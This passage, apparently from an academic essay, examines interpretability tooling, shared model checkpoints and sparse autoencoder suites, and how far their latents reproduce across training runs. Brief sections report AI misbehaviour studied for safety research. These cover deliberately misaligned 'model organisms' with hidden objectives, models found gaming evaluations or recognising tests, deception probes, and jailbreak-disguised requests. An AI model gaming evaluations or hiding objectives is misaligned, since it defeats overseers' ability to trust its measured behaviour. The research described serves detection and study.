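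To make this calculation exact, circuit-tracer holds the model's attention patterns fixed. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting circuits often miss the features that determine where the model attends. The graph also contains "error" nodes for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and it may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from these nodes. Earlier software required a set of prompts and a measure of success. Circuit-tracer needs only a prompt, which saves work, but users no longer choose what to compare the prompt with, as patching requires them to do.

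| Tool | What it standardises | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Names of locations across model families | The task, the corruption and the metric |
| nnsight and NDIF | How to write down an experiment and run it on a remote model | The same choices, and the names unless the user adds nnterp |
| pyvene | How to describe an intervention, with base and source inputs | The hypothesis |
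| SAELens | How to train, save and load SAEs | The model, the layer and the meaning of each entry |
| Neuronpedia | How a feature looks on the page | Whether to believe its label |
| circuit-tracer | What a circuit consists of and how to weigh its connections | The prompt, how much to remove, and the names and groups of features |

Even the libraries that don't prescribe a task steer users toward some tasks. The first code example in TransformerLens' documentation loads GPT-2, and its recommended tutorials cover induction heads and indirect object identification. Newcomers learn the software on problems that researchers have already studied heavily, much as the students Kuhn described learned physics from its standard problems. They can work through these problems without accepting any particular account of what a circuit is.

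If researchers gave up the idea that models represent concepts as directions, they could still use TransformerLens and nnsight to read and change heads and layers, but they would have to discard most of circuit-tracer. Its adoption is therefore better evidence of a shared view about features, though someone could still use it just to see what results it gives.

### Counting the users

In late April 2026, DepScope, a website that compiles statistics about software packages, showed 19,350 weekly downloads of TransformerLens on its *transformer-lens* page. A day later, its *sae-lens* page showed 18,241 for SAELens. The two figures should not be added together, because SAELens depends on TransformerLens and installing it normally installs both. At most, SAELens installations could account for about 94% of TransformerLens downloads.

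Download counts also don't measure the number of users. Many projects test their code automatically on a fresh machine and download every package again each time, and some users are never counted because they copy the code straight from the hosting site GitHub. Downloads can also differ widely between libraries with similar numbers of GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks. In an older, undated listing by Ecosyste.ms, SAELens had 313 stars and 16,800 downloads in a month, while a rival called dictionary-learning had 253 stars and 194 downloads. SAELens now has more downloads in a week than it then had in a month, so its use has probably grown a lot, though the number of users is still unknown.

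Software that depends on a library is better evidence, because somebody has at least written code with it. On the page for Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a 2025 appeal for money to develop TransformerLens, a supporter counted more than 500 public repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta, the evaluation organisation METR, and the safety groups Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The supporter was arguing for a donation, but anyone could check the figure. However, a student's exercise adds as much to the count as a published study.

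Papers that use a tool are closer to what a historian would want to count. NDIF lists 32 that used its service or nnsight, but it relies on researchers to email when they publish, so the list is probably incomplete. A citation can mean very little, since some papers cite libraries they don't use.

Very few people maintain this software. Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026, when Bryce Meyer stepped back, and PyPI's *SAE Lens* page names two maintainers, Joseph Bloom and David Chanin. When maintainers change a default, as Larson's release did with the treatment of weights, the change affects everyone who upgrades. A library can also have many users and still contain parts that no one has tried. In Mahale's study, one search objective crashed every time because of a mismatch between numeric types, which a single serious attempt to use it would have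 exposed.

### What the large laboratories use

It is harder to find out what researchers use inside the companies that train the most capable models. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an internal Anthropic tool for reading and changing activations in models too large for one computer. Users did this by attaching functions to named "probe points". By December 2021, Anthropic used the tool for "essentially all" of its interpretability work. Elhage and colleagues published the design but not the code, which was closely tied to Anthropic's models. Five years later, the company may well use something else.

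Google DeepMind has released more of its software. *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced that the company was open-sourcing Mishax, the in-house tool behind much of that project. *Penzai + Treescope* (2024) introduced another open toolkit from the company. With it, researchers can print the modified model to see every intervention, which makes a forgotten hook easier to spot.

Companies have a reason to keep separate tools. An open library loads published weights in a published format, and the weights of Claude and Gemini are secret. The appeal for TransformerLens mentioned this problem and included a promise that the new version would also work in closed environments. Repositories from Meta and the safety groups show that people there have used the library. Of the organisations the supporter named, only Meta trains very large models, and a repository is not enough to establish whether its researchers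 also use the library on unreleased models.

On open models, however, the laboratories clearly build on one another's work. A standard run of circuit-tracer on Gemma 2 uses a model and transcoders from Google and a method that Anthropic researchers published. The tool runs on TransformerLens by default, and users can do the entire run in a browser on Neuronpedia. Everyone involved has to agree on file formats and on what a transcoder should output. It seems unlikely that people would coordinate this closely if they thought the features were meaningless.

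The resemblance between the tools themselves is weaker evidence, because one person carried much of the design from place to place. Nanda helped build Garcon, modelled TransformerLens on it and later worked on Gemma Scope at Google DeepMind. The basic idea of a hook came from PyTorch. If several laboratories had independently arrived at attaching functions to named locations, we might conclude that the problem demands such a design.

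Researchers also share tools for studying models' behaviour, including two that don't need access to activations. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a framework in which a test consists of a dataset, a procedure for getting answers from the model and a scorer that grades them. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, released in 2025 and built on Inspect, uses one AI model to question another through long conversations and a third to look for signs of deception and other misbehaviour.

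*vLLM-Lens*, a library from the UK government's GitHub account, connects evaluations to interpretability by letting an Inspect test use a lie-detection probe as a scorer. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. An evaluator can report the probe's score alongside other scores without having an opinion on what the probe detects inside the model, which is close to the kind of trade Galison described.

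### Models as specimens

Interpretability researchers also share the models they experiment on. The most familiar is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI published in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters and runs on a laptop. It has little practical use now, but Mahale, who wrote that "comparability is the point", chose it because earlier work had used it.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, designed Pythia for research and released it in 2023 in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints from different stages of training for each model. It trained all sizes on the same text in the same order and released the tools to reconstruct that order, so a researcher can look up exactly what text a model had been trained on by any stage. The Allen Institute for AI followed with OLMo, a more capable family for which it publishes the training data, the code and many intermediate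 checkpoints. Barez and colleagues describe a tool called OLMoTrace that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text, which would be impossible if the training data were secret.

Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama are closer to commercial models in what they can do. Their developers publish the final weights but generally not the training text or intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can study the finished models but not how they changed during training.

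A more recent type of shared checkpoint is what safety researchers call a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to misbehave. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others published small models trained on narrow sets of harmful material, such as bad medical advice. The models, the smallest of which had half a billion parameters, also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The same year, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to discover it. Researchers have since made an open version of that model from Llama 3.3 70B, so people outside the company can try their own methods.

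These models are useful because someone knows which objective was planted in each. They are this field's closest equivalent to Hacking's lettered grid, and they share its weakness. An objective planted in a few hours of extra training may leave a much simpler trace than one that develops over the whole of training, so a method could find every planted objective and still miss a natural one.

### What saved training stages make possible

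A researcher can find a component that seems to produce a behaviour by studying a finished model, but needs checkpoints saved during training to check whether the two appeared at the same time. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic did this for induction heads in 2022. The heads formed abruptly early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Something else might have changed at the same time, so the researchers also altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, and the improvement came earlier too. They used Anthropic's own models, but TransformerLens' documentation links to an outsider's partial replication with open tools.

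Saved checkpoints also allow experiments on training itself. Pythia's developers resumed training from late checkpoints of several models, with masculine pronouns in the remaining data changed to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias on the developers' tests. Because each new model shared its earlier training with the original, they could attribute the difference to the changed text. Training a large model twice from the beginning would have taken far more compute.

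Checkpoints from different stages of training can also help researchers decide which research objects are stable. In 2024, Curt Tigges and others followed several circuits through Pythia's training, including the one for identifying indirect objects. The heads performing a given function changed over time, while the overall algorithm stayed much the same. If this holds generally, a list of heads describes a model only at one point in training, and the algorithm is the better candidate for a stable object. This is compatible with the evidence from patching, even though single heads looked more secure than whole circuits there, because researchers can agree about which heads matter in a finished model even if different heads mattered slightly earlier in training.

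Pythia's fixed data order makes comparisons between model sizes cleaner, but it can obscure why a mechanism appears when it does. If the mechanism appears at the same stage in every size, the cause could be something about learning in general or the particular text all the models were trained on at that point. Researchers need training runs with different seeds to separate these explanations. PolyPythias, published in 2025, added nine more seeds for each of five small sizes, changing both the starting weights and the order of the text.

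### When everyone studies the same model

Mistakes are much easier to find when researchers study the same model checkpoints. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the interpretability illusions that Makelov and colleagues had reported in GPT-2 small, both sides had identical weights. Neither could attribute the disagreement to an unusual model, so they had to argue about the method. Zhang and Nanda could likewise check their variants of patching against a circuit that others had already mapped. Copies of a checkpoint are more uniform than the organisms biologists share, since even two fruit flies of the same strain differ.

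A hundred studies of GPT-2 small still have a sample size of one model. They can show what is true of that model, but their agreement doesn't show that the findings hold for others. For example, Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was why other attention heads took over when the name mover heads were disabled. GPT-2's developers used dropout, but most newer language models are trained without it. If Wang and colleagues were right, this behavior of the field's best-known circuit might not occur in current models, and no amount of further work on GPT-2 small could have shown that.

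In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar compensation in a language model trained without dropout. So dropout cannot be the whole explanation, and the effect is probably not a quirk of GPT-2. Testing a second model did more to settle this than repeating the experiment many times on GPT-2 would have.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open model studied in each. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Much better open models existed by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the difficulty of running those models, which is the problem their own software addresses. Their figures stop in 2024, and researchers have since moved towards larger models.

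In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues compare the main sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs and warn that most of the evidence comes from Llama and Gemma models. Nobody has established whether the findings apply to other model families. The main published collection of SAEs for Gemma also uses a different design from the main collection for Llama, so any difference between the two collections could come from the design or from the model.

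Some of this concentration was intentional. Google DeepMind said it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best family of models for open interpretability research. That goal is reasonable, and so is choosing Gemma because someone has already done the expensive preparation. But a choice made for that reason is better evidence of what was available than of which model best represents other models.

How much this matters depends on how similar models are internally. Barez and colleagues distinguish whether separately trained models learn similar algorithms from whether they also represent information in the same way. Their survey finds support for similar algorithms in patterns and circuits that recur across models. The evidence for shared representations is weaker, and recent studies have found that it depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. An algorithm found in GPT-2 small therefore has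 a fair chance of appearing in other models, but a catalogue of Gemma's features may be of little use for studying them.

Small models may also lack the behaviour that safety researchers most want to understand. *vLLM-Lens* cites 2026 work by Read and others, who found one model gaming its evaluations and another recognising that it was being tested. The models had about 750 billion and one trillion parameters. Smaller models did not show the same behaviour, so researchers could not study it in GPT-2 small.

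The choice of model also limits the choice of tools. In its developers' test on a 30-billion-parameter model, *vLLM-Lens* collected activations about 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers ran the comparison on hardware for which they had tuned *vLLM-Lens*, and they expected a forthcoming version of nnsight to match its speed on a single GPU. They could also run three lie-detection probes on 371 examples in under five minutes, using a trillion-parameter model. But the library works only with the residual stream, so someone who wanted to trace a circuit through individual attention heads would need to extend it or use another tool. If researchers find mostly circuits in small models and mostly directions in large ones, part of the reason may be what their tools let them look for.

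The libraries make it easier to check whether a finding holds in other models. With TransformerLens or nnterp, trying a patching experiment on another model family can be as simple as changing the model's name and adjusting the prompts to its tokens. A researcher who has found a circuit in GPT-2 small could look for it in Pythia and OLMo the same afternoon. Finding it in models from different developers, trained on different data, would be much better evidence that the circuit is general than another laboratory finding it in GPT-2 small.

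## Public sparse autoencoder suites and the theory built into them

Attention heads are part of a model's design, but features have to be extracted, which researchers do mainly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Since 2024, several laboratories have published large collections of trained SAEs for open models. Like the oncogene probes, these suites have a theory built into them, because their makers had to assume a good deal about what a model contains.

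### More features than dimensions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a feature often can't be matched to a single neuron. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has its own direction and that an activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

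A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more features than that as directions, some of them overlap, and measuring one feature by projection also picks up a little of the others. This interference matters little when few features are present at once.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. The first feature adds its strength to a single number and the second subtracts its strength from it. If both features are rare, a value of 3 almost always means that the first is present with strength 3, and a value of −2 that the second is present with strength 2. A decoder that treats positive and negative numbers separately therefore makes few mistakes. A linear decoder cannot do this, so it misses at least half of the variation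 in each feature. If models store features in superposition, then, researchers need a nonlinear method to read them, and it will work well only if the features are rare.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear hypothesis, in which all concepts are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Probes and steering experiments support the weak version, but the strong one has counterexamples. In 2024, Joshua Engels and others found that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Superposition is harder to test because polysemantic neurons could have other causes. If a model stored its features at right angles to one another but tilted them relative to the neurons, each neuron would still respond to several features. Barez and colleagues also warn that methods like SAEs can find interpretable features in networks without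 superposition, so finding such features does not confirm superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE learns to copy a model's activation vector x after describing it with a few entries from a large dictionary. It does this in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder produces f, a list with one number for each dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction, which is a column of W_dec, by its number in f and adds up the results. (The b terms are learned constants.) In the original version, training lowers the loss

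L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the error in the copy, and the second is a penalty on the numbers in f, weighted by λ. Google DeepMind calls the dictionary entries "latents" to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features the model may contain. Many other researchers call both "features", which makes it easy to assume they match.

An invented example in two dimensions shows why the penalty matters. Suppose x = (3, 4) and the dictionary has three unit-length directions: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C rebuild x perfectly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the first and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so training favours C. This is correct if the model has a feature C. But if the model has features A and B that often occur together, C is a compound that the model does not use, and nobody could tell this from the loss.

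The main versions of the SAE differ in σ. Suppose the encoder's projections of x onto the three directions are 3, 4 and 5.

- ReLU, the original choice, sets only negative numbers to zero. It would keep all three, and the copy would be (6, 8), so training has to adjust the encoder until A and B no longer come out positive. The penalty also grows with the size of each number, so the loss is slightly lower if C gets 4.95 instead of 5. Researchers call this effect shrinkage.
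- TopK keeps the K largest numbers and discards the rest. With K = 1, only the 5 remains. Researchers choose the number of active latents directly and need no penalty.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Thresholds of 4.5 would also leave only the 5. The number of active latents can vary from token to token, and the penalty depends on how many there are instead of on their sizes.

Transcoders and crosscoders, two relatives of the SAE, are meant for tracing computation through a model. Circuit-tracer uses transcoders, whose latents describe what an MLP does. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that with attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is linear, which makes circuits easier to trace. A crosscoder learns from several layers at once, or from two models, and one latent can have a direction in each of them.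 A single latent can therefore represent a feature that persists through ten layers, while separate SAEs might list that feature ten times.

### The public suites

Google DeepMind published *Gemma Scope* in August 2024, with SAEs at three places in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Two months later, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suite for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, developed at Fudan University and two other institutions in Shanghai. Google DeepMind announced a second suite in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) and said it was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. Alibaba's language model team, Qwen, added another suite in *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

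| Suite | Models | SAEs | Latents in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (August 2024) | Gemma 2: 2B and 9B in full, some layers of 27B | Over 400, or over 2,000 counting different levels of sparsity | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope (October 2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | 256, including 64 transcoders | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3: all five sizes from 270M to 27B, with and without chat training | About 4,500, plus transcoders and crosscoders | 16,000 to 1 million |
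| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35B | 544 | 32,000 to 128,000 |

The SAE counts for the last two suites come from multiplying the published settings by the number of layers in each model. Google DeepMind put the main release of Gemma Scope at more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. The same kind of multiplication gives about 21 million for Llama Scope and about 37 million for Qwen-Scope.

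Making a suite takes a lot of compute and storage. Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes). The activations from one place in one layer of the 9B model filled about 100 tebibytes. For the second suite, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters.

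Few university groups could pay for this, and with a ready-made suite they don't have to. A researcher runs the open model, loads a trained SAE and sees which latents are active. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face gives the few lines of SAELens code needed to load an SAE. People who don't write code can explore latents from the largest Gemma 3 chat model in a browser, through Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

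According to Google DeepMind, researchers have used the first suite to study hallucination, identify secret information stored in a model and train safer models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the second to study what further training changes inside a model. Critics have used public suites too. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) wanted to test Anthropic's claims about features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its weights are not public, so they used open SAEs for Llama 3.1, assuming that different models learn similar features. Two of them work in a philosophy department in Munich and the third in a humanities division at Caltech. Without a public suite, they would have had to train their own SAEs first.

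### Assumptions that come with the download

He and colleagues are unusually explicit about the theory behind their suite. They list four properties that the superposition hypothesis attributes to a model's representations:

- the representation breaks down into independent, interpretable features (decomposability);
- each feature has a direction, and the length along it gives the feature's strength (linearity);
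- only a few features are active at a time (sparsity);
- there are more features than dimensions (overcompleteness).

The design of an SAE reflects all four. The decoder can only add up fixed directions, σ and the penalty keep the number of active latents low, and the dictionary in Llama Scope has 8 or 32 times as many entries as the layer has dimensions. The makers also have to choose a dictionary size, which affects how finely the SAE divides a layer. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 latents and a medium level of sparsity to most people looking for features connected to a behaviour. Anyone who follows this sensible advice also accepts its choice of how finely to divide the layer, perhaps without noticing.

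An SAE produces a dictionary whether or not these assumptions are true. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle, which could reasonably count as a single feature. Each latent was active on its own arc of the circle, and the loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until there were dozens. In a simulation with one such feature among many ordinary ones, that feature took up most of the dictionary, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

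Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real models. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs stopped dividing the shape. Still, in their circle example, counting latents would badly miscount the features.

Google DeepMind compares Gemma Scope 2 to a microscope. Hacking thought people could use a microscope without any theory of it, since practice taught them which marks to ignore. This practice is harder to get with an SAE, because nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check the latents against.

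Researchers can make such a list for artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built activations from known features and trained four leading kinds of SAE on them. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. This is like failing to read most of the letters on Hacking's grid. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than artificial ones, but reproducing activations well is not enough to show that an SAE has found the right features.

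### Splitting and absorption

Even if a model's features are directions, the training loss can lead an SAE to learn latents that don't match them. Suppose a layer represents mathematics with a direction m, and algebra and geometry with two weaker directions, a and g. A text about algebra produces m + a, and a text about geometry produces m + g. A small SAE may have only one latent for both, which points roughly along m and doesn't distinguish algebra from geometry. A larger SAE can have one latent for m + a and another for m + g. It then reconstructs each activation exactly with only one active latent, but it no longer has a latent for mathematics in general.

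Researchers call this feature splitting. It is a problem for anyone who takes latents to be the model's own basic units, because a larger dictionary has different latents. It is harmless when the goal is to describe the texts in finer detail, since the descriptions from both dictionaries can be true.

Absorption is more troublesome. In 2024, David Chanin, Joseph Bloom and others examined latents that seemed to detect the first letter of a word. One latent was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The penalty explains why training would produce this gap. Let s be the direction for "begins with S" and t the direction for whatever else is particular to "short". Suppose s and t are at right angles and each is present with strength 1. Two separate latents then give a penalty of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the latent for "short" points along s + t instead, it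 can rebuild the same activation alone, with strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 0.14. The general latent stays inactive, although the model still represents that "short" begins with S.

This can happen whenever a specific feature always occurs with a more general one. The first letter of a word is a trivial example, but a latent for deception could similarly fail to activate on one familiar kind of deception, and anyone using it to detect deception would miss those cases.

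Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training to reduce absorption. A small part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on. The latents in the smallest part therefore can't leave gaps for later ones to fill. McDougall and colleagues still list feature splitting as an open problem and ask whether this method helps with it. Their work looks like what Kuhn called puzzle-solving, since they change the loss function to fix a problem but keep the assumption that activations should be explained with a dictionary of directions.

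### Disappointing results and a larger suite

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for detecting harmful requests, a task that someone might care about regardless of any interest in SAEs. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The researchers trained detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. If latents correspond to the concepts that a model uses, a detector built from a few latents should not depend on accidental patterns in the training data and should work well on new cases.

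Instead, a linear probe on the raw activations, which takes very little compute to train, was nearly perfect even on the new cases. A detector that used a single SAE latent could not even fit the training data. A detector that used about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues trained them on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

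The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. A detector could therefore have learned the formatting instead of the harm. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods gave similar results on this kind of problem too. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

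It is unclear what these results mean for the theory. Smith and colleagues note that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the SAE is working properly and the probe has found a mixture of many concepts. Or the concept may be there and the SAE missed it. The first explanation lets someone keep the theory however the detector performs. Either way, they concluded that SAEs were the wrong tool for this job.

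They also doubted the larger hope that latents would capture "true concepts" inside the model, and said it was unclear whether such concepts exist. They lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field was "over-invested" in them, but still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures.

Later that year, Google DeepMind released a much larger suite. In the opening summary of *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues say that SAE research has become a lower priority, but they hope the suite will be useful to the community anyway. They released it partly because other researchers had been using SAEs and transcoders to trace circuits, and because they were encouraged by the quality of the open research that used the first suite. They were still interested in circuits and in debugging strange behaviour, but "less excited" about inventing new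 kinds of SAE.

The laboratory also became more careful in describing the theory. In 2024, it wrote that a significant fraction of activations seem to be sparse sums of vectors that correspond to meaningful features. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues wrote that sparse sums of "dictionary vectors" seem to approximate many activations well. The change in wording is small, but it fits the doubts that Smith and colleagues had expressed.

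Opinion in 2026 is divided. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering which features exist, and supervised methods such as probes for finding a known concept. Ronge and colleagues extracted features from Llama 3.1 and steered the model with them, but the steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and they had trouble telling similar features apart. Shi and colleagues highlight another result from Korznikov and colleagues, that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A high score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that training has found anything in particular.

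*Qwen-Scope* is much more optimistic. It argues that SAEs have been used to analyse finished models for too long and should become tools for developing them. In one example, a Qwen3 model began mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen team ranked the latents by how active they were, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it. The model then answered only in English. The team also used latents to reduce the same fault through further training, to detect toxic text in several languages, and to compare benchmarks. These uses give developers a reason to adopt SAEs even if they have no interest in how the model works.

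### A package that came apart

Fujimura used "standardised package" to mean a theory combined with standard techniques, and in 2024 the SAE suites came close to fitting this description. Supporters of the oncogene theory had offered other scientists experiments to do, and Google DeepMind similarly published a list of open problems that Gemma Scope might help to solve. Some problems on such lists, like why features split, arise only for people who have already adopted SAEs, so a newcomer who works on them takes up the theory's questions along with its tools. He et al. hoped that open SAEs would become a "common language" for the field, which is close to what Galison meant by a pidgin.

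The comparison works less well after 2025. The cancer laboratories that sent probes to their colleagues were promoting a theory they believed in. Google DeepMind gave away Gemma Scope 2, its larger suite, after members of the same team had questioned whether the things it was supposed to find exist. If its makers could give it away despite these doubts, others can download it despite them too. Its use is therefore good evidence that people find it convenient, but not that they believe in the theory.

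Some uses of latents rely on the theory more than others. A developer who wants to stop a model from drifting into Chinese needs a direction that does this with few side effects, whether or not it is one of the model's own features. Someone who uses latents to look for faults in a dataset can check each suspected fault by reading the texts. Tracing a circuit relies more on the theory, because every node in the diagram is a latent, and the diagram explains the model only if the model uses something like those latents.

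The benchmark comparisons in *Qwen-Scope* may depend on the theory most of all. *Qwen-Scope* treats each latent as a "micro-capability" and considers two benchmarks similar if they activate largely the same latents. But because latents split in larger dictionaries, the number devoted to mathematics depends partly on dictionary size. A different dictionary could make the same two benchmarks look more or less alike, even with the same questions and model.

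So this history looks like a package whose theory and techniques have partly separated. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* calls superposition "a hypothesised cause" of polysemantic neurons, gives the formula for an SAE and introduces Gemma Scope 2. Researchers can repeat this background without strongly believing it. Yet the theory still affects what they study, because a group that cannot afford to train its own SAEs has to work with the latents in the published ones. Whatever its members think a feature is, such a group may keep describing models in terms of those latents as long as the suites are free and the alternatives are expensive.

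## Whether independent methods find the same objects

A single published SAE suite doesn't show whether a second training run would have produced the same latents. Two runs of the same recipe are not independent instruments in Hacking's sense, because they share nearly all their sources of error. But disagreement between them would still count against the method. As *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, a method that learns a different dictionary each time cannot be reliably recovering the true one, if there is one.

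### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed that set the starting weights. Latents come in no particular order, so they paired the latents of two SAEs by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They did this once for the encoder's directions and once for the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

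By this rule, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a latent with a clear label may still be missing from another run. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent it was paired with in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

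Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They took one SAE and gave each latent i in it a score:

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a match for latent i) / 95

The average score was about 0.75, but few latents scored near it. About half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable latents also contributed less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often, and the reconstruction still degraded much less than when they switched off the stable ones.

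The 0.75 need not contradict the 30% or 42%, because the studies differed in method and setup. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder's directions, which is more lenient, and used a different model and a smaller dictionary. Paulo and Belrose had found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows or as more latents are active at once, and rises with longer training. The gap does not come from the threshold, which was 0.7 in both studies, or from the one-to-one pairing, since each group also tried the other way of matching and got almost the same answer.

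Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In the GPT-2 experiments, an older ReLU SAE had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it reproduced less of the variation in the activations (83%, against 89% for TopK). The amount of training data matters even more when there is little of it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2% of latents strictly matched the larger run, and after 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction came close to its final quality much sooner, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well while its dictionary is still changing. Longer training does not remove the problem, since Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

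Two SAEs from the same public suite can also agree because of a shared setting that nobody meant as part of the experiment. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Another group had successfully matched latents between neighbouring layers using that suite, and Paulo and Belrose think the common seed probably helped.

### Larger dictionaries have different latents

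In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the dictionary instead of the seed. They called a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests the completeness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by "stitching" them together, adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the combined dictionary is probably counting something twice. In GPT-2, 657 latents in a dictionary of 1,536 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary had missed such features altogether, rather than describing them more coarsely.

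To test whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", an SAE whose inputs are the directions in another SAE's dictionary. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. The sparsity penalty encourages such compound latents, since one active latent for a blue square adds less to the penalty than two separate latents for blue and square.

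A meta-SAE is itself an SAE, so it would produce some decomposition of any input. It also accounted for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. But its parts resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and a language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time. These results are decent evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are compounds.

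Some latents recur when the dictionary size changes. For a transformer trained on molecules, *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that over 80% of the latents in a small dictionary recurred in a larger one at early layers, with a similarity above 0.9. At other depths the figure was 55–65%. These results are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues, who also found many close matches but objected to treating any one size as the correct list.

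### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

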